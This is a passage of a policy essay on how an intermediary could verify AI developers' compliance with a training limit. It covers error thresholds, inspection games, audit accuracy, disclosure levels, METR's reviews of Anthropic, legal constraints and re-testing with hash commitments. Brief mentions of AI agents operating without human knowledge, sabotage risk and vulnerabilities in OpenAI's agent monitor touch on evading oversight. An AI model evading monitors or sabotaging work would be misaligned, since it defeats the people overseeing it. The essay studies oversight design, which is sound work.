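O'Neill derives the same rule from the values that a government places on four outcomes: accusing or staying silent when the other side has cheated, and accusing or staying silent when it has complied. In his version, C_FN is the difference in value between accusing a cheat and staying silent about one, so it includes only the part of the violation's harm that an accusation would have avoided. If a verdict has no consequences, C_FN is zero, even when the violation is real.

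Both errors therefore tend to do more harm as the consequence becomes more severe, and the threshold depends on which harm grows faster. Suppose a verdict leads only to closer inspection. A compliant developer loses some staff time and a little secrecy, while inspecting a developer that has committed a violation might expose it in time to stop the training run. If missing a violation is nine times as harmful as inspecting for nothing, the threshold is 10%. One positive test is then enough, even at the low base rate, because it raises the probability of a violation to 31%.

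A payment is harder to justify. The accused loses roughly what the others gain, and its main purpose is to discourage future violations. If the two errors are about equally harmful, one test is enough to justify a payment at a 5% base rate, where the verdict is right 70% of the time, but not at a 1% base rate.

The most serious consequence of a noncompliance verdict would be to release all the other members from their own promise. If the verdict was wrong, five companies may train past the limit for no reason, and that training can't be undone. If it was right, the release helps rivals catch up but leaves the public with more of the models the agreement was meant to prevent. Apart from its value as a threat, then, a release does limited good even when the accused is guilty. If a wrongful release is nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding one, a release is justified only when the verdict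 is at least 90% likely to be right. At a 1% base rate of violations, positive results from two independent tests would meet that threshold. If the tests share a tenth of their false positives, a positive result on both is right only 80% of the time, which is too low to justify a release.

These ratios are illustrative, and the parties would argue about them, but the thresholds are so far apart that a single verdict of "noncompliant" would not work well for every purpose. An intermediary that had to be 90% sure before saying anything would stay silent in many cases that clearly deserved a closer look. If 10% were enough, the other members would be foolish to abandon their promises because of its verdict. If the attestation included the intermediary's level of confidence, the agreement could attach a different consequence to each level.

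### Better tests and fewer cheats

Developers choose whether to cheat, and their choice depends partly on the test. The base rate can therefore change with the test, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed, like the frequency of a disease. Game theorists model this kind of problem with inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether somebody who may want to break a rule has done so. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the ideal inspection scheme induces the inspected party to obey.

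O'Neill's paper models one state that decides whether to cheat and another that sees the result of an imperfect test and decides whether to accuse it. Both know how good the test is. O'Neill works out what each side would do with a poor test and with a much better one.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signal if there is none | 20% | 10% |
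| Chance that the inspected state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that a "guilty" signal is right | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation despite an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

A "guilty" signal from the better test is less believable. The inspected state cheats much less often because it knows the test has improved, so a larger share of the remaining "guilty" signals are mistakes. The observing state is still better off, because it suffers fewer violations and can trust an "innocent" signal.

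The 50% in the table arises because O'Neill made the two errors equally bad in this example, which sets the threshold for accusing at a 50% chance of guilt. If the observer accused after every "guilty" signal, the other state would cheat less and most accusations would be wrong, but if the observer never accused, the other state would cheat freely. In equilibrium, the observer is indifferent between accusing and staying silent, and accuses after about 62% of "guilty" signals.

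In an agreement among AI developers, the share of verdicts that are mistaken could rise because members have stopped cheating. A critic who looked only at how many verdicts were overturned on appeal could easily condemn an agreement that was working well.

A better test does not always deter more cheating, though. In another of O'Neill's examples, the better test is especially reliable when it signals guilt, and the observer becomes more cautious about accusing in response. The rate of false accusations falls from 24% to 10%, but the chance of cheating rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides prefer the new test, so a small increase in cheating can be acceptable when false accusations fall this much.

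Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied which conditions keep an arms agreement going when no third party can enforce it. One of his paradoxes is that states will use verification technology less often when it is better. A simple inspection game shows how this can happen. If a cheat gains g, an inspection detects cheating with probability d, and a caught cheat loses L, then inspecting with probability q deters cheating when q × d × L is at least g, so q can be lower when d is higher.

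Checking less often would also reduce false accusations. If the intermediary in the example checked twice a year instead of every quarter, the chance of falsely accusing a fully compliant developer in a given year would fall from 38% to 22%. But a violator could train for twice as long before the next check, which matters a great deal at the current pace of AI progress.

### Cooperation that fails when nobody cheats

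False accusations can also undo an agreement that every member is keeping. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this with a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. A cartel works against the public, unlike a safety agreement, but its members have a similar problem. Each would profit by secretly breaking the agreement, and none can see what the others produce, only the market price. That price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if customers happen to buy less.

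In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price and all restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then start cooperating again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes this costly breakdown more likely. With the right trigger price and length of breakdown, cheating is unprofitable.

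So nobody cheats, and the firms know it, because each can work out that the others have no reason to. Yet cooperation still breaks down from time to time because demand is sometimes low. The value of the arrangement to a firm is

V = δ/(1 − β) + (γ − δ)/[1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F],

where γ is its expected profit in a period of cooperation, δ its expected profit in a period of competition, β the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, F the chance in each cooperative period that low demand sets off a breakdown, and T − 1 the number of periods the breakdown lasts. The first term is what the firm would earn if it always competed. The second is the extra it gains from the cartel, which shrinks as false alarms become more frequent or breakdowns longer.

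Green and Porter give an example in which cooperation has a 2.5% chance of breaking down each week and each breakdown lasts ten weeks. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average before each breakdown, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s, which Green and Porter think may have worked this way.

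The same arithmetic applies to the AI example. With six compliant developers and one test, the chance of a false verdict in any quarter is about 11%. If every noncompliance verdict suspends the whole agreement for a year, the agreement would be suspended about 31% of the time even though nobody had broken it. With two independent tests, the share of time suspended falls to about 1%.

In Green and Porter's model, the firms cannot overlook accusations they don't believe. If they ignored a low price because they trusted one another, each would realise that overproduction would also go unpunished, and the trust would no longer be justified. A cartel that followed the reporting threshold would stay silent in every one of these cases, since the probability of cheating is zero, and it would collapse. The threshold minimises the expected harm from mistakes once the evidence is in, but it doesn't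 account for how the members' expectations affect their behaviour beforehand.

A compliant developer already runs a risk f of punishment, and cheating raises that risk to d, so the deterrent is the difference, d − f. This difference is 88 percentage points with one test and about 81 with two independent tests. The penalty would have to be about 9% larger to deter equally well with two tests, but each compliant developer's risk of a false accusation would be fifty times smaller, so the second test seems well worth adding. By contrast, an appeal body that overturned half of all verdicts at random would halve both false accusations and the deterrent. Appeals help only to the extent that the body hearing them can tell guilty developers from innocent ones.

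O'Neill points out that a government would gain by committing in advance to a fixed standard of evidence for declaring a violation, but that once the evidence met that standard, it might prefer to stay silent to save the treaty. The commitment isn't believable unless something forces the government to keep it. For AI developers, an intermediary bound by contract might solve this problem, because it would have to apply the agreed standard even when the members would rather not pursue the matter.

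Unlike a market price, an intermediary can also name the developer it suspects. The firms in Green and Porter's model cannot punish one suspect separately, so the punishment falls on all of them. A safety agreement could impose inspections or payments on the accused developer alone, and suspend everyone's obligations only when the evidence is very strong.

### How often auditors are wrong

Financial auditors make a somewhat similar judgement. When an auditor seriously doubts that a company will survive the next year or so, it adds a going-concern warning to its report on the company's accounts. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these warnings by checking which of the warned companies failed, and which of the failed companies had been warned.

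*Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covers 414 publicly traded US banks from 2002 to 2023. Of the banks that received a warning, 65.2% did not fail within twelve months. Of the banks that failed, 89.7% had received no warning.

The paper calls the 65.2% a false-positive error rate, but it is the share of warnings that were wrong, not the share of healthy banks that received one. Failures made up 3.1% of the sample. If that is a share of yearly observations, the other figures imply that auditors issued warnings for only about 0.6% of the banks that survived the year. An auditor who almost never warns about a healthy bank can still be wrong in two warnings out of three because failures are rare, just as most verdicts in the AI example are wrong at a 1% base rate.

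Other American companies had similar outcomes. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with …* examined 2,921 companies' first warnings between 1999 and 2015 and found that 16.8% entered bankruptcy within a year. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions* reports that over 70% of warnings for the 2025 financial year repeated one from the year before. Much of this repetition reflects lasting financial trouble, but it also means one struggling company can account for several apparent false alarms.

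The British evidence is about missed failures. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examined the 250 largest publicly traded UK companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and found that three in four had no warning in their last audited accounts. The best of the four largest audit firms, KPMG, had warned about 38% of its failed clients, and the worst, EY, about 20%. Auditors also missed cases that should not have been difficult, having warned about only 20 of the 39 companies that were making losses and owed more than they owned.

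Brackley and colleagues argue that the threshold for a warning should be low, because it is better to warn about a company that survives than to reassure investors about one that fails. In terms of the reporting rule, they think C_FN is much larger than C_FP. For example, a 17% chance of bankruptcy justifies a warning if a missed failure costs at least five times as much as a false alarm. So a company's survival after a warning does not prove the auditor wrong.

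The researchers attribute the missed failures partly to incentives. Auditors want to keep good relations with their clients, and from 2015 to 2022 fines for poor audits averaged 0.16% of the Big Four firms' revenue. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, replied that the research had neglected company directors' role in corporate failures and the government's decision to drop planned reforms. Both points affect who is to blame, but not how many companies failed without a warning.

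Expertise seems to reduce errors. In the bank study, auditors that specialised in banking within one state made fewer errors of both kinds, while larger audit firms and national specialists mainly missed fewer failures. This modestly supports using an intermediary whose staff know the members' systems well.

The comparison is limited because an auditor forecasts a failure, and the warning may change the outcome by scaring off lenders or pushing managers to raise money. An AI intermediary judges something that has already happened, which should be easier, although the accused developer controls most of the evidence.

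Auditors have a clear advantage over an intermediary because they find out within about a year whether a company survived. An intermediary may never learn that it missed a violation, so it could go years without a known mistake and still have a poor detection rate. Member developers could get a better estimate before the agreement begins by giving the intermediary models and training logs whose true status they already know, including some with planted violations. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for their verification layers, along with red teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system. Until somebody runs such trials, any figure for how often an intermediary is wrong will be a guess, and an accused developer will have good reason to dispute it.

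## What may the intermediary disclose, and to whom?

A developer that hears of a verdict against a competitor will want to know what it is based on. But nearly all the evidence comes from inside the accused developer, which showed it to the intermediary in confidence. The other members must take the verdict on trust if the intermediary discloses too little, but disclosing too much gives competitors the information that the members hired the intermediary to protect. Every developer will then show the intermediary less next time.

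### Six levels of disclosure

Suppose again that the intermediary has found a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69, where the agreed limit is 0.70. It could disclose this in at least six ways. One is to give the accused a gist, which is a summary of secret evidence detailed enough for the accused to answer it. The intermediary could also send the gist to the other members.

| Disclosure | In the example | What rivals can check | What the accused developer loses |
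|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The developer was noncompliant this quarter | Nothing, except the intermediary's past record | Reputation, and sometimes a little secrecy |
| Commitment breached | It trained a model past the limit on log-perplexity | Whether the breach matters to them | Rivals learn that it has a model below 0.70 |
| Gist | Two tests on different texts put the model below the limit; the developer says it was only an experiment | Whether the reasoning makes sense, and roughly how likely the verdict is to be right | Some detail about what the model was for |
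| Redacted report | The method, scores and margins of error, without the training details | The method and the arithmetic, if the redactions spare them | Whatever it fails to redact, and whatever rivals infer from the gaps |
| Full evidence to a sealed panel | A few outsiders who promise secrecy see the logs and run the model | Only the panel's conclusion | Little, unless somebody on the panel leaks |
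| Full publication | Everyone sees the logs, test results and correspondence | Everything they have the skill and equipment to check | Its secrets, permanently |

How much a bare verdict reveals depends on how many promises the agreement contains. If the members have made ten different promises, rivals who hear that one of them was noncompliant learn very little about its technology. If the limit on log-perplexity is the only promise, they learn that the company has a model below 0.70. A clean attestation would then also reveal something, because it suggests that the company does not yet have such a model.

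The intermediary can disclose how sure it is of a verdict without revealing anything about how the accused trained its model. In the earlier calculation with a 1% base rate, a verdict from one test was right 31% of the time, and a verdict from two independent tests was right 95% of the time. A rival that receives only the verdict cannot tell whether it rests on one test or two. The intermediary could add one sentence stating that two tests with no shared data agreed.

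The exact score is more sensitive. Rivals need to know that the model was below the limit by more than the measurement error, but if they knew whether the score was 0.62 or 0.69, they would also learn how far ahead the company is. If the penalty depends on the size of the violation, the intermediary could report a range.

Unlike the other options, a sealed panel changes who sees the evidence. Rivals learn no more than they would from a bare verdict, but someone other than the intermediary has checked the verdict. The agreement could also require that rivals receive a gist and that the panel confirm it fairly summarizes the evidence they don't see.

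### What METR could publish

No AI evaluator is known to report to a developer's rivals, so the closest precedents are the terms on which evaluators publish. METR's terms have varied considerably, even within 2026.

METR's nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic required a check before METR published its review of the February risk report, and along with this check, Anthropic had a veto over publication. The check was mainly for redactions, and METR could have told readers if Anthropic had made any. METR wanted future checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the work, that a review was under way. This is a useful protection against a veto, because outsiders could at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

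METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, and is the closest precedent so far for an intermediary working with several rivals. It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, for notice only, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

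Any company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public material about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It resisted redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

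These were reasonable concessions in a voluntary pilot, but silent exits would defeat the purpose of an agreement between rivals. A developer that expected a noncompliance verdict could leave without the others knowing, and they would keep holding back in return for a promise that no longer existed. An intermediary also can't avoid comparisons, since an attestation that faults one member compares it with the other five that got clean ones.

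METR has a method for judging whether redactions are fair. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR read the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the company reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

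Anthropic labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic justified the fifth redaction on public safety grounds, and METR would have also cited operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

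### The November assessment

Redactions mattered far more in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

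Anthropic had a contractual right to redact confidential material from the report by its evaluator, METR. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers.

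METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

What remained was mostly an analysis of benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader with only this evidence could easily settle on a number well below 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took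 METR to be implying that it had published only the case it was allowed to make, and that a stronger one existed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Full publication might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

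A developer's right to redact a report is more dangerous when the report accuses that developer. The developer could remove the best evidence against itself as a trade secret, then complain publicly that the case was thin. An agreement could reduce this temptation by barring the developer from redacting the verdict, the commitment at issue, the intermediary's confidence, or the fact that redactions occurred. Someone other than the developer could also rule on whether each redaction protects a real secret.

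The intermediary would need a right to report when a planned check is dropped, as well as when text is redacted. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR told its readers this, and also that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The members of an agreement therefore have good reason to settle access by contract instead of leaving it to each company's goodwill.

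### A fight over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

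The companies' replies, as summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), were not denials. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of its risk analysis. The November redactions show that a company can keep considerable control even without a veto.

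Reuters also reported that the companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, it would exclude an intermediary, whose job is to work at every member.

The intermediary could apply a narrower rule to individual staff by assigning a separate team to each developer. METR already does something similar, letting only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename such as "playful-panda". But separate teams may interpret the same limit differently, so a few people would have to see enough of every case to keep the standards consistent.

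METR's confidentiality policy also warns staff that they can reveal information by confirming that they do *not* have access to something. An intermediary could reveal just as much by staying silent. If it issued clean attestations for five members on Monday and nothing for the sixth, people would guess why. It should therefore issue all the attestations together, on a fixed date that gives an accused developer time to reply first.

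### The case for showing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. Cotra also thinks much of the talk about verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because most of those claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

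Publication would help the companies themselves. Cotra observes that companies find it socially and legally very hard to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public information, which rarely has enough detail to copy a safety practice and see whether it works. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company employees from faster development. And it would let others judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

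Cotra offers METR's report on July's Hugging Face incident as an example of how much an evaluator can disclose. The report included a methods appendix but no prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she can, which is not true of the November assessment.

Her argument is about claims on open scientific questions, which are much less precise than a limit of 0.70 on a specified test. The benefit of judging the evaluator applies best here, because an intermediary's error rate will stay unknown if nobody else sees its evidence. Sharing information between companies is more difficult. Details of how a developer monitors its models could make its rivals safer, but details of how it reached 0.69 would help them reach it too.

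Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the developers' case for limiting disclosure. Some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as facts about computing power and training. Anthropic proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

The risk of misuse is clearest when a finding concerns a weakness that somebody could exploit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, although METR had not verified this. Delaying disclosure is sensible in such cases, because a vulnerability is much less useful to an attacker once the company has fixed it.

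Delaying disclosure works less well for secrets about training methods, which can stay valuable for longer. Anthropic's argument that its information could accelerate other developers is stronger than an ordinary appeal to commercial secrecy, because reports that helped others go faster would defeat the purpose of an agreement to slow down. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular one. A Reuters source with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

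Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in November, but accepted them if the assessment would not have been available otherwise. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full report. A developer has less to fear from readers who cannot train a competing model, but a congressional committee is more likely to leak the report than a sealed panel.

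Much of the evidence about an intermediary's reliability doesn't involve any one member's secrets. Before the first accusation, the intermediary could publish its test procedure and how often it erred on models with planted violations. Rivals would then need to learn less about the accused developer to judge a verdict.

### Twelve months to fix it

American audit regulation compromises between secrecy and publication. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The public part of its inspection reports describes faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of a firm's quality control, the systems meant to prevent faulty audits, are confidential at first. Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, they stay confidential if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

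The firm can comment on a draft before the board issues the report. If the firm later disagrees with the board's decision about whether it has fixed the problem, it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review that decision.

This gives the firm a strong reason to spend its effort on repairs instead of a public argument. Meanwhile, people who rely on the firm can't see the criticisms. Investors could not read the board's criticisms of Deloitte's quality control, from a report dated May 2008, until the board published them in October 2011.

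The rule would suit some safety promises. If a developer's system for monitoring its models has a gap, the intermediary could tell the developer privately, set a deadline, and tell the other members only if the gap remained. Publishing the weakness immediately might help an attacker. The rule would be a poor fit for a limit on training. A developer can stop a training run and delete the model, but its staff will remember what they learned, and rivals would spend up to a year keeping to a limit that the developer had already exceeded. At the recent rate of improvement in OpenAI's published scores for its own models, log-perplexity falls by about 0.16 in a year, many times the 0.01 overshoot in the example.

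### When the auditor must go over the client's head

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor discovers a likely illegal act by its client. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. Management then has a chance to remedy it.

The auditor must also report its conclusions to the whole board if the act has a material effect on the company's accounts, the company fails to take timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

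The company gets to report itself first, but it can't prevent the report. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports to the SEC. An auditor still makes several judgements, such as whether the company's response was adequate, and an auditor that wants to keep its client may be inclined to find that it was.

The White House accord resembles the first half of this procedure, since an auditor need only report its findings to the company's own board. An agreement among developers could add the second half by giving the accused developer a day or two to notify the other members and requiring the intermediary to notify them if it doesn't. Section 10A also shows that the outside recipient need not be a competitor. A regulator or a sealed panel could receive the full report, while rivals received only the commitment breached and a short summary.

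### Ferrari's secret settlement

Formula One's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has tried resolving a suspicion about one competitor without telling the others what it found. Rival teams suspected Ferrari of gaining power illegally from its 2019 engine. The FIA investigated, and on 28 February 2020 it announced a settlement with Ferrari whose details would remain confidential. Ferrari agreed to help the FIA improve engine monitoring and to assist with research on emissions and fuels.

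On 4 March, all seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines issued a joint protest. Mercedes, Red Bull, McLaren, Renault, Racing Point, Williams and AlphaTauri said they were surprised and shocked, demanded full disclosure, and reserved the right to take legal action. Haas and Alfa Romeo, which bought their engines from Ferrari, did not join them.

The next day, the FIA explained that it was not fully satisfied that Ferrari's engine had always been legal. But it doubted that further action would produce a conclusive case, because the matter was complex and it was impossible to obtain unequivocal evidence. It also pointed out that its rules allowed confidential settlements. Ferrari maintained that it had always complied.

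The FIA had in effect reached a third verdict, that it could not determine compliance, and at first it did not disclose even that. The rivals had neither a finding against Ferrari nor an assurance that the engine was legal. Secrecy also did little to help Ferrari's reputation. When the team fell from second place in the 2019 championship to sixth in 2020, many observers took the drop as proof that it had cheated, although a slower car does not prove that the previous one was illegal.

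The FIA could have published a summary on the first day, naming the rule at issue, the state of the evidence and the checks that would follow, without revealing how the engine worked. That might not have satisfied the seven teams, but they would have had less to guess about. The teams had to keep following the engine rules whatever they thought of the settlement, but AI developers with a right to leave their agreement might do so in response to a secret settlement.

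### Legal limits on disclosure

Confidentiality contracts are the most obvious limit on how much the members of an agreement can let the intermediary disclose, and the easiest to deal with. A nondisclosure agreement needs an exception for each thing the intermediary may tell each audience. Developers have to accept these exceptions before anyone is accused, because an accused developer has little reason to agree to them. The contract also has to deal with information that belongs to others, such as a supplier or another member whose code served as test text.

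American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A developer can show a secret to an intermediary that has promised confidentiality without losing this protection, but publication ends it permanently. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee of the intermediary could not count on that immunity when reporting that a developer broke its promise, because exceeding a privately agreed limit is not in itself illegal. The immunity also does not cover disclosure to the developer's rivals.

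A false positive could expose the intermediary to a defamation claim, because it is a damaging and untrue statement about the developer. In the United States and England, an honest statement to people who share a legitimate interest in it usually has some protection. The speaker can lose that protection by acting with malice or by telling people who have no such interest, so a confidential notice to five other members is safer than a press release. The developer can also consent in advance to the publication of verdicts. Careful wording helps too, since "two tests put the model below the limit" is easier to defend than "the company cheated".

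Competition law limits what the intermediary may tell rivals, even if every member consents. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging sensitive commercial information can violate them, even when it passes through an intermediary. A developer that received its competitors' exact scores every quarter might learn that it could safely delay its next model or raise its prices. The intermediary should therefore report only whether each company passed or failed, and send this to compliance staff instead of the people who plan products. Publishing a finding can raise fewer concerns than exchanging it privately, because customers learn of it too, but rivals can also use public announcements to coordinate.

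Securities law may require disclosure of a verdict that the agreement would have kept private. A verdict could move the share price of Meta or of Google's parent, Alphabet. Employees of other members who traded on it before it was public could be committing insider trading, so the intermediary would need to limit who hears the verdict, and members would need to restrict trading by those who do. In the United States, a listed company has no general duty to announce every important fact at once, but it must not mislead investors. If it has told them that it keeps its safety commitments, it may have to correct that statement after a verdict. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter. It generally requires companies with shares traded there to publish inside information as soon as possible, and allows delay only in limited circumstances.

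An accused developer might therefore have to announce a verdict while its appeal was pending, even if the intermediary had kept quiet. The developer's announcement would be the first account most people read, and the intermediary should have the right to correct it.

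## How can the accused developer answer the evidence?

A developer accused of training past an agreed limit has an advantage over most defendants, because it holds nearly all the evidence. But it doesn't know how the intermediary reached its finding, and it may not know who prompted the investigation. A fair procedure has to give the developer enough information to defend itself, while preventing it from altering or hiding its records.

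Courts have faced the same problems in cases about terrorism suspects, frozen bank accounts and aircraft subsidies. The members of an agreement could borrow from those rulings, though the rulings do not bind a private intermediary.

### Notice, access and time

The notice should be specific enough for the developer to check it against its own records. The European Court of Justice separated specific allegations from vague ones in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*. The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The judges went through the committee's five reasons one at a time. One was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The judges found this too vague because the committee had not named the firms or the extremists or given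 any dates. A claim about a Bosnian bank was specific enough because it named the bank and described the attack that people might have planned there.

By that standard, "the developer trained a model past the limit" would be too vague. A proper notice would identify the saved version of the model, the date, the clause of the agreement, the score with its margin of error, and the version of the test.

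The developer also needs to see how the intermediary reached its result, including the code that computed the score and the correction for tokens. The test text is harder to share, because sharing it spoils it for later tests. The intermediary could disclose the text it used and keep other text in reserve, or show the text only to an outside expert chosen by the developer. Disclosure is probably better for a limit on log-perplexity, because new text is plentiful. Good capability tests are expensive to write, so showing them only to the outside expert makes more sense.

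The time to reply can be short. In April 2026, METR and Anthropic went from a draft review to a finished one in thirteen days, even though they were arguing about more than a single score. At the rate OpenAI's published scores have improved since February, two weeks of progress would lower log-perplexity by about 0.006, which is tolerable if the developer has kept its records in order.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. An outsider can't easily tell a correction from a concession if the two sides exchange drafts in private. The intermediary could therefore keep the versions of its finding from before and after the developer's reply, and give both to whoever hears the appeal.

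### How a re-test could work

Desai imagines an evaluator that finds a serious vulnerability in a model and a developer that disputes the finding. She writes that the evaluator should defend its evidence and that the developer must then decide whether more testing is warranted. Leaving that decision to the developer may be acceptable when no other company's obligations depend on the answer. Under an agreement between rivals, however, either side should be able to demand one re-test that the other cannot refuse.

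An accused developer could answer the evidence with a second test, as athletes can under the split-sample rule in drug testing. Officials seal part of an athlete's sample at the start so that a laboratory can test it if the first part comes back positive. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model. It would also have to preserve its training checkpoints, logs, code and data until the time for disputes had passed.

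The developer would send the intermediary a cryptographic commitment each time it saved one of these files, so that it could show later that it had not altered the file. The commitment is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, computed from the whole file by a program called a hash function. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The intermediary can hold the fingerprint without learning anything useful about the model. For a short log entry whose contents somebody might guess, the developer would add a secret random number before computing the fingerprint. At the re-test, the evaluator would compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the one the intermediary holds.

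A match proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that a log was accurate to begin with or that the developer declared all its training runs.

An evaluator can check a training log by repeating part of the training. The evaluator starts from one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether this produces the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues include such partial re-runs in their verification scheme. The evaluator should choose the segments at random, after the developer has committed to all of them. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments, checking 20 would give a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one. Checking 60 would raise this to about 95%.

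That many checks would be slow, however. Suppose the original run took 90 days and the developer saved it in 1,000 equal segments. Repeating 60 of them would take the same data centre more than five days. Baker and colleagues propose doing such analysis on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that neither can tamper with the work. A cluster with a hundredth of the original computing power would need about a year and a half. The intermediary would therefore have to do most of these checks during training and leave only a few for a dispute. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

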